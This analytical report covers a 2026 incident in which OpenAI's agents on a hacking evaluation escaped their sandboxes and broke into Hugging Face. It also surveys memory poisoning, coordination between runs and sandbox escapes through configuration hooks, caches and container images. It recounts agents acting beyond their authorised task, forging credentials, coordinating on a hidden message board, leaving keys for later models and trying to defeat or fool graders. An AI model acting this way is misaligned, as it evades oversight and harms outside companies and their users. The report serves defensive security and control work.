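METR's findings are good support for the worry that agents may act as a collective. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face and another had posted a working copy, over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. Many recognised that this was outside their task. One partly justified continuing by saying that its "peers" were doing it. Agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but give the others useful information, which an agent working alone would have no reason to do.

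METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but it didn't run the experiments that would settle the question. It also notes that the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for by 13 July, and that some of their coordination may have been a distraction.

Agents also used the board to warn newcomers that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Much of their joint effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into defeating this check. METR believes that OpenAI used no such grader, in which case the effort was unnecessary and agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out by cheating.

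There is less evidence that the agents developed goals of their own. Most were still trying to pass their tests, although some helped other agents to their own detriment. Communication also occasionally restrained the agents. When one asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

One proposed remedy is to give agents an official channel and monitor it. Clark discusses a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems with a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of solutions. After they had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Only 14% of the agents cheated, while 24% objected to the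 cheating or reported it. Nobody was monitoring the feedback channel in real time, and the objectors had no way to remove a false solution.

An official channel can spread a bad idea as quickly as an improvised one. But with an official channel, the operator knows where to look and can intervene if someone is monitoring it. OpenAI seems to take improvised channels seriously, since it now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as a reason to escalate an incident.

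Shared services can also undermine an evaluation, even if the agents only exchange harmless hints. A test usually treats each run as a separate measurement, but runs that exchange information can have correlated results. If the average correlation between n runs is ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. For example, 100 runs with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as nine independent runs. The score also no longer measures what one agent can do alone. Agents that are meant to cooperate need a common channel, but separate evaluation runs should share nothing that any of them can change.

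### Separating what runs share

The most direct way to keep isolated agents from communicating through a shared service is to give each run its own store, such as a private package cache that is deleted with the sandbox. No other run can then read a message left there. Separate stores take more space. If each of 1,000 runs needs 5 GB of packages, the copies take up 5 TB. An operator can avoid most of this by keeping one base copy that no agent can change and giving each run a private layer for its own additions. With 50 MB of additions per run, the total falls to about 55 GB.

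The private stores must not fetch missing packages through a common cache that agents can influence, because isolated agents could then communicate through that cache. Without a common cache, runs may download the same package many times. Helper agents working on one task can share a store, but then the operator has to treat the whole team as one run.

Any service that several runs still share should be read-only, meaning that nothing an agent sends can change what another agent receives. A label such as "reader" doesn't guarantee this, and neither does allowing only read requests, because a package cache that fetches on demand changes when an agent reads from it. The operator therefore has to choose the packages and load them before the run.

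Under this rule, some installations will fail because agents often discover what they need only as they work. These failures can also undermine the rule's purpose, because an agent that can't install a necessary package has an impossible task, and impossible tasks led agents to probe OpenAI's repository. The operator could have a process outside the sandbox review requests and add packages during a run, but this takes time, and the added packages should be available only in the run where an agent requested them.

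Agents also should not see one another's activity. They may need a list of available packages, but they don't need to know who fetched them, when, or what other users recently added. The operator can keep those records in a log that agents can't read. Developers then lose conveniences such as usage statistics and shared error reports, and may find it harder to work out why an installation failed.

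Some signals will remain, because one agent's heavy use can slow the service for everyone. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents that would narrow these channels with measures such as releasing requests at fixed intervals and padding outputs to standard sizes. These measures add delay and traffic and, according to the paper, can't eliminate covert channels completely. The remaining leakage may be acceptable for an ordinary coding agent. An operator who can't accept it could give each run separate hardware as well as a separate store, at much greater expense.

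Clearing the store between runs stops an agent from leaving material for its successors. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found code and key material that earlier agents had left in the repository's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Clearing the store makes the next run slower to start because it has to reload its packages. Clearing also destroys evidence, so the operator should first copy the store somewhere that agents can't reach. OpenAI took its compromised repository offline on 5 July and preserved its storage.

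Clearing is the weakest of these measures on its own, since it does not stop agents that run at the same time from exchanging messages. OpenAI's fresh installation of 6 July contained no old messages, but agents had a new board within three days. Training had also reinforced the use of such channels in some of these agents, and wiping a server could not undo that. Separate stores would have prevented the board even if every agent had looked for one. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment that runs its agents, and says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk agents can still reach.

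## State that outlives a run or is used by other systems

Giving each run its own store keeps runs from exchanging messages, but agents usually have to produce something that other people and programs will use. A developer who has an agent repair a date function wants the repaired version in the product, and an assistant that records a customer's preferences is useful because later sessions read them. A file an agent writes may therefore do nothing inside the sandbox but can have an effect later, when a more privileged program runs it or a more privileged person relies on it.

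*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes ways around the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, rather than breaking the sandbox itself. For example, Cursor's Python extension, which worked outside the sandbox, ran a copy of Python in the project folder, where the agent could alter it.

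Google downgraded the two Antigravity reports because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user or persuade them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. This is only mildly reassuring, since developers routinely use coding agents on code they have not read.

How dangerous a piece of state is depends largely on who reads it:

| State | Reader | Reader's authority | When |
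|---|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | A later session, sometimes for another user | That session's tools and accounts | When a task resembles the stored entry |
| Configuration file | A code editor or the agent's harness | The user's own account | At a restart, or when the agent finishes a turn |
| Build cache | A later build or release job | Often publishing credentials | At the next build |
| Container image | The software that starts containers | Whatever the new container may access | When a container starts or restarts |
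| Proposed code change | Automated checks, then a reviewer, then the live product | The build server's credentials, then the product's | On submission, and again after release |

### Agent memory

A language model retains nothing between sessions by itself, so developers add a memory system that stores notes and puts the relevant ones into later prompts. Memory poisoning means getting a false or malicious note into this system. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent that acts on the email may leak one invoice, but if it also saves the claim to memory, it may forward every later invoice too.

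*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory that an attacker wants stored. The attacker controls only the document. The paper separately measured how often a model stored the false memory, how often it was retrieved in a later conversation, and how often the model then acted on it.

When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about things like the user's preferences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. Of the false memories meant to steer an agent's actions, GPT-5.4 stored 97% and Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. In later agent tasks on a related topic, the memory system retrieved the false memory 94 to 98% of the time, and models acted on retrieved false memories 60 to 89% of the time. Unrelated tasks rarely triggered the false memory.

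An attack has to succeed at all three stages, so its overall success rate is roughly the product of the three rates. For Sonnet 4.6, this is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 3.7%, which is near the bottom of the 3% to 66% range that Pulipaka and colleagues report for related agent tasks. Sonnet 4.6's rate was low almost entirely because the model rarely stored the entry. Once the entry was in its prompt, the model acted on it more often than not.

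Yang and colleagues followed poisoned entries over more sessions. They built 155 sequences of tasks, such as office work and banking, and added one malicious instruction to a single tool result early in each. They observed the later sessions under five memory systems. When all the tasks in a sequence were of one kind, the instruction took effect in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. After an automated process refined the instruction, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

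Four of the five systems stored some form of the original instruction in at least about 98% of runs, so the differences arose mostly after storage. One of them, Graphiti, retrieved it in only a third of later sessions, probably because its search returns short extracted facts instead of full records. The instruction also spread, because when an agent acted on it, the memory system could record that action as a new entry containing the same instruction. Deleting the original entry may therefore not remove the instruction from memory.

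Correct records already in an agent's memory offer some protection against memory poisoning. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies a health-records agent whose users share one memory. An ordinary user tries to make the agent return one patient's data in place of another's. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials when the memory was empty, but in only 6.67% when it already held a few correct records, including some about the patient.

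That experiment used one pair of patients, six stored records and a search that compares spelling instead of meaning, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other systems. Yang and colleagues also found that existing memories weakened the attack more in some memory systems than in others. After about 50 harmless sessions, the malicious instruction never took effect with Letta but still took effect in 45% of runs with Memora.

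*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memory shifted their answers towards the attacker's target in 55 to 67% of cases. Poisoned entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from users.

A model can also write the bad entry without any attacker. During a long task, the model's context window (the text it can read at once) fills up, so the harness has the model write a summary and continue from it. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, in one training run, OpenAI found 27 such summaries that resembled jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model ignore its rules. At least one of them changed a model's behaviour.

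### Configuration files that run commands

Many coding tools read project files that tell them how to build, test or launch the program. Some of these files can contain hooks, which are commands the tool runs automatically at set moments. An agent that can write such a file can therefore make the tool run commands later, outside the sandbox and under the user's account.

GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Code's Linux sandbox. The sandbox protected one of the settings files only if it already existed when Claude Code started. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add a hook, which would run with the host's privileges when Claude Code restarted. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2. The advisory appeared on 6 February, but Cohen and Fogel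 listed no known vulnerabilities for Claude Code in their comparison of 25 February.

*CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a similar flaw in Cursor. Until version 3.0.0 fixed it, an agent could create a project file containing hooks, and Cursor could run them when the agent finished a turn, without the user's specific approval.

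The file followed Claude Code's settings format, although Cursor is a different product. An operator therefore has to protect the settings files of every tool that might open the project, not just those of the agent in the sandbox. A list of these files goes out of date whenever someone installs a new tool. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same limits as the agent where possible, which would contain a hook even if nobody had protected its file.

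### Caches and container images

A build cache can carry files from a job with few permissions to one with many. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. Willison (2026) explains that this agent had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions, but its job shared a cache with the nightly release job, which did. A bug report with hidden instructions could lead the agent to alter the cache, and the release job would then use the altered files. The small company in the earlier example made the same mistake with its package cache.

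On 17 February 2026, an unauthorised party used a compromised token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that this version was available for about eight hours and that its only change was to install another, legitimate program. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. The shared cache was a design error, but its role in the theft is plausible rather than confirmed.

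Container images carry a similar risk because operators usually refer to them by name. An agent that can change which image a trusted name points to can determine what a later container runs.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes an agent that exploited the company's package repository, which also cached container images. A previously unknown flaw let the repository fetch an image from one source and store it under the name of another. Beginning on 9 July, the agent used the flaw to replace a trusted image belonging to a cybersecurity test with one that it controlled. It did this so that the machine it was supposed to attack would start from the replacement image, which would have let the agent run commands there and complete its task.

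OpenAI confirmed that the replacement had worked, but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the image. If the test system had created or restarted a matching container, it could have run the agent's image automatically. OpenAI does not say that any safeguard prevented this, so perhaps no such container started in time.

An operator can specify an image by its hash, a short value computed from the image's contents, instead of by its name. Any change to the contents produces a different hash, so the container software can reject a substitute. The operator has to keep the expected hash somewhere agents can't write.

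### Keys left for a different model

Earlier agents had left three things in a part of the repository's cache that required no login: an encrypted key for signing login credentials, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model reused them.

OpenAI says the model that reused the files belonged to the same family as Astra, then its next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Retraining or withdrawing the model that left the files would not have prevented their reuse.

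The agents could make a new credential whenever they needed one, so they didn't have to keep a program running in the repository. A search for suspicious programs or unfamiliar accounts could therefore have found nothing while the key still worked. Deleting the files would have removed the copy of the key they contained, but any other copies would have kept working until the key was replaced.

### Proposed code changes

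Programmers usually make changes on a branch, a separate line of work on the project's code. They then open a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge the branch into the main version. The merge is a release step, but a pull request can have effects before anyone merges it.

One of these effects is disclosure. OpenAI told a model to post the results of an AI training benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub and opened a public pull request. Maintainers could reject the request, but the results were already public.

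Automated checks may also run the proposed code. On 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, its agents used a stolen Hugging Face key to modify a private code repository and open a draft pull request. This triggered Hugging Face's automated checks, which ran code that contacted a machine over the network. The pull request was closed without being merged, released or deployed, but the agents' code had already run on the system that checks changes.

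The coding agent that fixes the date bug could cause more damage in the same way. Suppose that it can't reach any production system, but can submit a branch to the company's code repository. The build server, which holds the password for the live database, tests every new branch:

1. The agent repairs the date function. It also changes the test script, perhaps because a web page contained hidden instructions. It submits both changes on a branch.
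2. The build server detects the branch and starts the tests before anyone has read the changes.
3. The test script runs with the build server's permissions. It can read the database password and use it to change live data.

Every system in this chain works as designed. The company could break the chain in several places:

| Arrangement | When the agent submits the branch | After a reviewer accepts it |
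|---|---|---|
| Build server holds the password, review before merging | Unread code runs with the password | Accepted code runs with the password |
| Build server holds the password, review before testing | Nothing runs | Accepted code runs with the password |
| Unprivileged build, separate deployment credential | Unread code runs without the password | Accepted code may run with the password |

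If the build server holds the password, the branch has to be reviewed before the tests run, because a later review would be too late to prevent damage. Reviewing first delays every test, and developers usually want test results before they spend time on a review.

An unprivileged build avoids this delay. The company tests branches on a machine that has no production credentials and no network route to the database. The altered test script still runs, but there is no password for it to steal. This machine must not share a writable cache with the release job, or the company would repeat Cline's mistake.

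The password then moves to a deployment job, which starts only after a reviewer has accepted the change and the company has merged it. The separate credential keeps unreviewed branches away from the database, but it doesn't make accepted code safe. If a release changes the layout of the database's tables, the deployment job has to run a script to make the change, and the agent may have written that script. The date function will also run inside the live product with the product's own access to data. The company therefore depends on the reviewer to notice harmful code, and reviewers should take particular care with any script that the deployment job runs.

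### Comparing the remedies

Deleting the sandbox after each run removes anything stored only there, including an altered settings file if the agent was working on a copy of the project. But it does not remove a branch, cache entry or memory already saved outside it. OpenAI gave each evaluation run its own container, yet the key material survived in the repository. After the July incident, the company had to rebuild the compromised cluster along with its database and storage.

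Provenance records show who or what created a piece of state, and from which inputs. Cohen and colleagues want coding tools to distinguish files created by the user, the repository and the agent, and to record when a program outside the sandbox runs something the agent influenced. Their company, Pillar, sells software for this purpose. Provenance records don't block anything by themselves, but a tool could use them to reject hooks that an agent wrote, and investigators could use them to find everything derived from a poisoned entry.

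Agent memory systems merge and summarise entries, so provenance has to survive rewriting. A cautious rule, in the spirit of Biba's integrity model, is to give each new entry the lowest trust level among its sources. For example, a summary of entries at levels 3, 3 and 1 gets level 1. But a few doubtful sources can then gradually lower the trust level of much of the memory. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found a related problem with trust scores, where a strict threshold could reject every entry and a lenient one missed subtle attacks.

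Signing a build's artefacts (its finished products, such as packages or container images) prevents substitution. The builder computes a signature from the artefact and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the artefact has not changed. This could have stopped OpenAI's test system from running the replaced image, as long as the system checked signatures and the agents could not reach the signing key. If agents obtain the signing key, as they obtained the repository's credential key, checking signatures no longer helps. A valid signature also doesn't mean the contents are safe, because a build server that signs everything it builds will sign harmful changes too.

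Treating all agent output as untrusted means limiting the program that reads it. For example, editors don't run hooks from files the agent could write, test machines hold no secrets, and an assistant asks the user before a remembered preference leads to a payment. Unlike review, these limits protect the operator even if nobody recognises the harmful file, so they seem the best default, although they make tools less convenient. They can't cover everything, since the repaired date function is useless until the company lets it run in the live product. Someone, usually a human reviewer, has to decide when to allow that.

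### Can reviewers keep up?

Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. If a company's agents submit 60 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review carefully, review takes 15 hours a day, or five hours each for three people. As the queue grows, reviewers will be tempted to approve changes they have only skimmed. Anthropic gave the same reason for reducing its permission prompts.

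Review alone is a weak safeguard, even when reviewers are attentive. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful changes and an agent submits 20 harmful changes, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent.

People still take part in much of the difficult work, but they are not necessarily checking it for hidden damage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers used agents more between January and August 2026. For tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful attempts needed at least one human intervention. Someone who intervenes may only be helping a stuck agent continue, and interventions will probably become rarer as agents improve.

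Changes don't all need the same scrutiny. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval when an agent creates or modifies automation that runs on the host. If 6 of the company's 60 daily changes affect hooks, build scripts or deployment scripts, reviewing those carefully takes an hour and a half. The company can review the other 54 more quickly only if the product itself has narrow permissions, because ordinary product code can also do harm once it is live.

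Another model can do some of the reading. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's Codex, a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments with records of the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the experiments after the incident, and because the reviewer misses some actions, an agent may still get a dangerous one past it by trying repeatedly, as it could with a human reviewer. Agents may also try to manipulate the reviewing model. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to fool automated graders by tampering with their outputs or printing misleading ones.

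Finally, the company can limit its agents to submitting only as many changes as its reviewers can read properly. This gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive. If the build is unprivileged, though, a change waiting for review cannot access the live database, so the delay adds little risk.

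## How OpenAI's agents got from a sandbox to Hugging Face's production systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents working in sandboxes with no direct internet connection gained administrator access to Hugging Face's production systems. They exploited several previously unknown software flaws, but much of their progress came from getting systems with more network access to act for them. The agents were taking the ExploitGym hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its released products from helping with attacks. According to METR, most of the agents ran on OpenAI's internal research model, as did most of those on the message board.

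### 26 June: administrator access to the package repository

OpenAI meant the agents to use their shared credential only to install packages. Artifactory, the package repository, was supposed to enforce that limit by checking the digital signature on any credential before accepting the rights listed in it.

According to OpenAI, an old function for renewing credentials accepted a forged credential that claimed administrator rights and returned a valid one with those rights. Agents then created administrator accounts and installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the repository's server.

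A correct signature check would have stopped the agents, but OpenAI didn't know the check was faulty. The attack also relied on a legitimate renewal, so a non-renewable credential that expired with each run would probably have blocked it.

OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, so the later break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on these administrator rights. But agents had taken over a service that many sandboxes could reach, and OpenAI put a patched copy in the same position.

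### 8 July: internet access through the repository

Unlike the sandboxes, the repository had an internet connection. OpenAI expected it to use the connection only to download packages, but an agent could make it request an address the agent chose and pass back the reply.

Agents had first reached the internet this way on 26 May. The replacement server refused three early attempts, but shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July an agent got through to the public bug tracker of an open-source project. The server had been online for about 47 hours by then.

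A firewall could have limited the repository's connections to the package registries it copied from, so agents exploiting the flaw could have reached only those registries. This would have left a small gap, since anyone can publish a package on a public registry. Loading the packages in advance and keeping the repository offline would have closed that gap.

OpenAI (2026) first wrote, on 21 July, that the models moved through its research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. Its August report instead describes the repository itself relaying their requests. The August account is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and fits METR's reading of the transcripts.

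The July statement also called the test environment "highly isolated". That was an overstatement, because tens of thousands of agents there could use a service with its own internet connection.

### 9 July: out of the sandbox, but not onto the internet

Each sandbox ran inside a parent virtual machine and was supposed to stop the agent from controlling that machine. On 9 July an agent gained root access to its parent virtual machine, which gave it full control. Another agent independently did the same that night. OpenAI does not explain what weakness let them do this.

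The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. Root access on the parent machine evidently did not allow the agent to change those controls. It went through the repository instead.

Breaking out of the sandbox had therefore not helped the agent reach the internet, and other agents had been online since the previous day without breaking out. A stronger sandbox might have prevented the escape, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, which required putting the repository under the same network restrictions as the agents.

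The same day, an agent looking for solutions found an application that was open to the internet. A customer of Modal, which rents out cloud computing, was running it for CyberGym, a test closely related to ExploitGym. The agent exploited the application and got root access inside the customer's container. It found no useful solutions there, but the container was a more convenient base for the agents than the repository, because it could run programs and send kinds of web request that the repository could not relay.

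The accounts disagree about how well the customer had protected this application. OpenAI's report says the application required no authentication, but the report's own timeline describes agents sharing a key for it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, mentions a weak key. Proper authentication would have prevented the agents from using the application as a base, but they would still have had internet access.

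### 10 July: credentials that other people had exposed

The control at this stage was the secrecy of Hugging Face users' access tokens. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the agents' message board. METR's account of the discovery mentions only two working credentials. Neither report explains the difference, but one token with write access was enough for the next stage.

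With someone else's token, an agent could upload a dataset as an established user. This mattered because agents were having trouble registering as new users. METR reports that agents tried to create accounts and that Hugging Face's site rejected some of these agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. OpenAI has seen no successful registration.

Hugging Face could have prevented this step by searching its public datasets for its own tokens and cancelling any it found. The users could also have chosen tokens that expired or were read-only. OpenAI controlled neither measure, so it had to stop the agents at an earlier step.

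The agents treated other services the same way. They found a leaked credential for an account at a storage provider, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and used the account to store stolen data and attack tools. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI counted four outside accounts on four services, two of which the agents only read from.

### 11 to 13 July: from one uploaded dataset to whole clusters

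When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face processes it so that visitors can preview the contents. The programs that do this, called workers, constantly take in files from strangers, so they should treat uploads purely as data and hold nothing an attacker would want.

Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return one of its own internal files as if it were part of the dataset. The file contained production credentials. This worked because the software let the dataset specify where its contents were stored and didn't check that the location belonged to the dataset.

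About eleven and a half hours later, an agent used a different flaw, in which the software ran text from a dataset's configuration as code. This let agents run commands on a worker, and they eventually did so on 41 workers.

The agents controlled the compromised workers by writing state, in this case commands in a public Hugging Face dataset. A script on each worker checked the dataset for new commands and saved the results there, so the agents and workers never had to connect to each other. In a filter that checked only destinations, the traffic would have appeared as a Hugging Face worker contacting Hugging Face.

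The workers belonged to clusters, which are groups of machines run by one management system. That system gave each worker an identity with enough permissions for agents to obtain root on one of the underlying machines. Agents then used a worker's identity to read the credential for a tool that gave access to other clusters. They used that credential to list about 54 possible destinations.

By early on 12 July, agents had what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, although its report also describes that access as read-only. In another cluster, they had created a container with control over its host. They had started from a single worker less than 13 hours earlier.

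Hugging Face kept its source code behind a private network, so a stolen password alone should not have been enough to reach it. The agents found a key to that network among the cluster's secrets, used it to connect the Modal customer's container to the network, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Fixing either dataset flaw alone would not have been enough, because each exposed credentials. Restricting the workers would have been a better fix. If they had held no production credentials and their identity had allowed them only to prepare previews, agents could have taken over all 41 workers and still had no route to the clusters or the source code.

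### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before either Hugging Face or OpenAI had traced the attack to an OpenAI safety evaluation. It correctly identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system that had entered through a malicious dataset and spread to several clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one.

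Hugging Face's first disclosure and OpenAI's report differ on how the agents got in. Hugging Face described two flaws that let a dataset run code, while OpenAI says the earlier technique read files but ran no commands. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, as Willison summarises it, also begins with a flaw that let the agents read files, so the first disclosure was probably imprecise on this point.

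Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or applications, but OpenAI reports that its agents uploaded malicious datasets and that one agent reused a public dataset repository to store private data it had taken. Both statements can be true if Hugging Face was referring only to content that other users relied on, but its disclosure does not define tampering.

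When Hugging Face published its first notice, it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers. OpenAI's report shows that it had, with agents taking rows from private datasets and downloading a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face added findings about customer content on 27 July and later corrected the length of the campaign and its description of the datasets. Dubach considers the first notice's cautious wording right for what the company knew at the time.

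Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and that Hugging Face published much more of its technical evidence than OpenAI did. METR describes part of the prompt, which included instructions to use only the specified vulnerability and a warning that agents would fail if they used another approach.

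### 19 July: escalation inside OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face was over by 14 July, but agents continued to attack OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a separate series of events that did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

On 13 July, agents broke into the package repository again. The repository processed a package's contents before checking that they were safe, which let agents run code on its server and steal the key it used to sign credentials.

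The repository ran in a container, which was supposed to keep anyone who took over the repository from reaching the host machine. On 19 July, agents noticed that the host's Linux kernel had a flaw that had recently become public. They downloaded an existing exploit, adapted it and obtained root on the host. A kernel update would have stopped that exploit, if one was available in time. Running the repository in a microVM would also have made the escape harder.

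From there the agents moved quickly, partly because OpenAI had given some service accounts, which are accounts used by programs, more permissions than they needed. The agents became administrators of the cluster and read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials, including those for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If the service accounts had had fewer permissions, root access on one machine might not have led to control of the cluster.

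Agents also set up load balancers, which direct incoming traffic, and this may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal environment to the internet. OpenAI had designed its network controls mainly to stop agents from getting out, but by this point agents had enough authority over the network to give outsiders access.

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents captured a flag at 17:34 UTC that day by solving the challenge as intended. OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs three minutes later.

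### What held

On 9 July, the block on direct internet access stopped an agent that had root on its own parent machine. This is the clearest case of a control that worked under attack. The replacement repository was also secure for a time. Agents failed that day to turn ordinary credentials into administrator ones, but they succeeded four days later by another route.

At Hugging Face, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took over a worker and obtained its host machine's credentials. When the agent tried to list more of the cluster and read its secrets, the cluster denied the requests. Some permissions were therefore narrow enough, but other agents reached secrets through different identities. Every identity that a worker can obtain needs narrow permissions, because an attacker will use the one with the broadest permissions.

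Modal stated that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." OpenAI's account supports this, because the agents had root only inside the customer's container and never reached Modal's systems or other customers. Although the isolation protected Modal from its customer's mistake, it could not protect Hugging Face from what the agents sent out of the container.

OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on its products, which ran separately from the research environment. Hugging Face reported in its disclosure that its container images and published packages were clean. If the agents had altered these, the damage could have spread to everyone who installed them.

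The agents' own behavior helped limit the damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face noted that whenever an agent sent a destructive request to the company's cloud provider, it asked the provider only to simulate the action (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). No control required this caution, and an attacker who wanted to destroy data would have behaved differently. Most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded were unsuccessful.

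### Why the agents wanted to get in

Agents rarely gave up on their ExploitGym tasks, even those that were probably impossible. OpenAI's own evidence shows that the search for test solutions cannot fully explain why they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI first said they did it to steal those solutions, and in its August summary it still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. But OpenAI reports in the same summary that most agents already had the correct flag, which they had worked out from public code. They kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it.

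METR puts more weight on the scorer (the grader). It examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour of 11 July. Of these, 97 expressed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. About 60% were motivated mainly by learning about the scorer, and about 30% by finding solutions or records.

An AI model made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them in detail. The categories also overlap, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see what the scorer accepted. Still, METR's explanation seems stronger, since it accounts for the agents that already had an answer. Answer-seeking better explains the beginning, when agents were asking one another for test material hosted on Hugging Face.

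The difference affects which precautions would have helped. Keeping solutions off the internet does little to stop an agent that already has one. Telling the agents truthfully that no such check existed might have removed their main reason for the attack, but it would also have ruined the test, because they could have submitted the flags they had worked out.

The transcripts released in August contradict Forlini's suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. METR quotes an agent that noted the user had authorised attacks only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, after which a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

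### Was the breach foreseeable?

One reading of the incident is that its many new vulnerabilities made it unforeseeable. The release notes for a corrected version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Hugging Face's dataset flaws were also new, so operators had no patches to install for any of them.

The alternative is that the breach was likely because both companies relied on shared services with too much authority. The stages support the two readings to different degrees:

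| Stage | Previously unknown flaw? | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|
| Repository administrator, 26 June | Yes | Many runs shared a renewable credential |
| Internet access, 8 July | Yes | The repository could contact the internet on an agent's behalf |
| Root on parent machine, 9 July | Not disclosed | None reported |
| Leaked tokens, 10 July | No | Tokens still worked after their owners had exposed them |
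| Hugging Face workers and clusters, 11–13 July | Yes, more than one | Workers could obtain production credentials |
| OpenAI's cluster, 19 July | No for the kernel, yes for the repository | Service accounts had excessive permissions |

New flaws let the agents into several systems, but how far they could go depended on what those systems were allowed to do. In a repository without internet access, one of these flaws would have let the agents disrupt package installation and probably exchange messages. The repository had internet access, so the agents were able to use the flaw to reach another company.

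The dates are also evidence against the first reading. Agents had used the repository to reach the internet six weeks before the July attack, and had become its administrators in June. By 6 July OpenAI had good reason to expect another flaw, even if it could not have predicted which one. Fixing flaws one at a time was unlikely to contain agents that needed only two days to find another way out.

Sharing discoveries made success much more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack takes four steps and each agent has a 1% chance of finding any given step. A lone agent has a 0.01⁴ chance of finding all four, or one in 100 million, so even with 1,000 isolated agents, the chance that one of them succeeds is only about 1 in 100,000. If the agents share what they find, only one of them has to find each step, and their chance of completing the attack is (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)⁴, or about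 99.98%. Agents running on the same model probably overlook many of the same things, which would lower the 99.98% figure. But the gap is so large that OpenAI could not safely judge the risk by what one agent could do.

A package repository with internet access can be safe enough for ordinary developers but a poor boundary for a large-scale hacking test. Many companies let their build machines use one, and most have not had a breach like this, so it is fair to object that this criticism is hindsight. But those machines run ordinary installations, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the test, with large budgets and without its usual safeguards.

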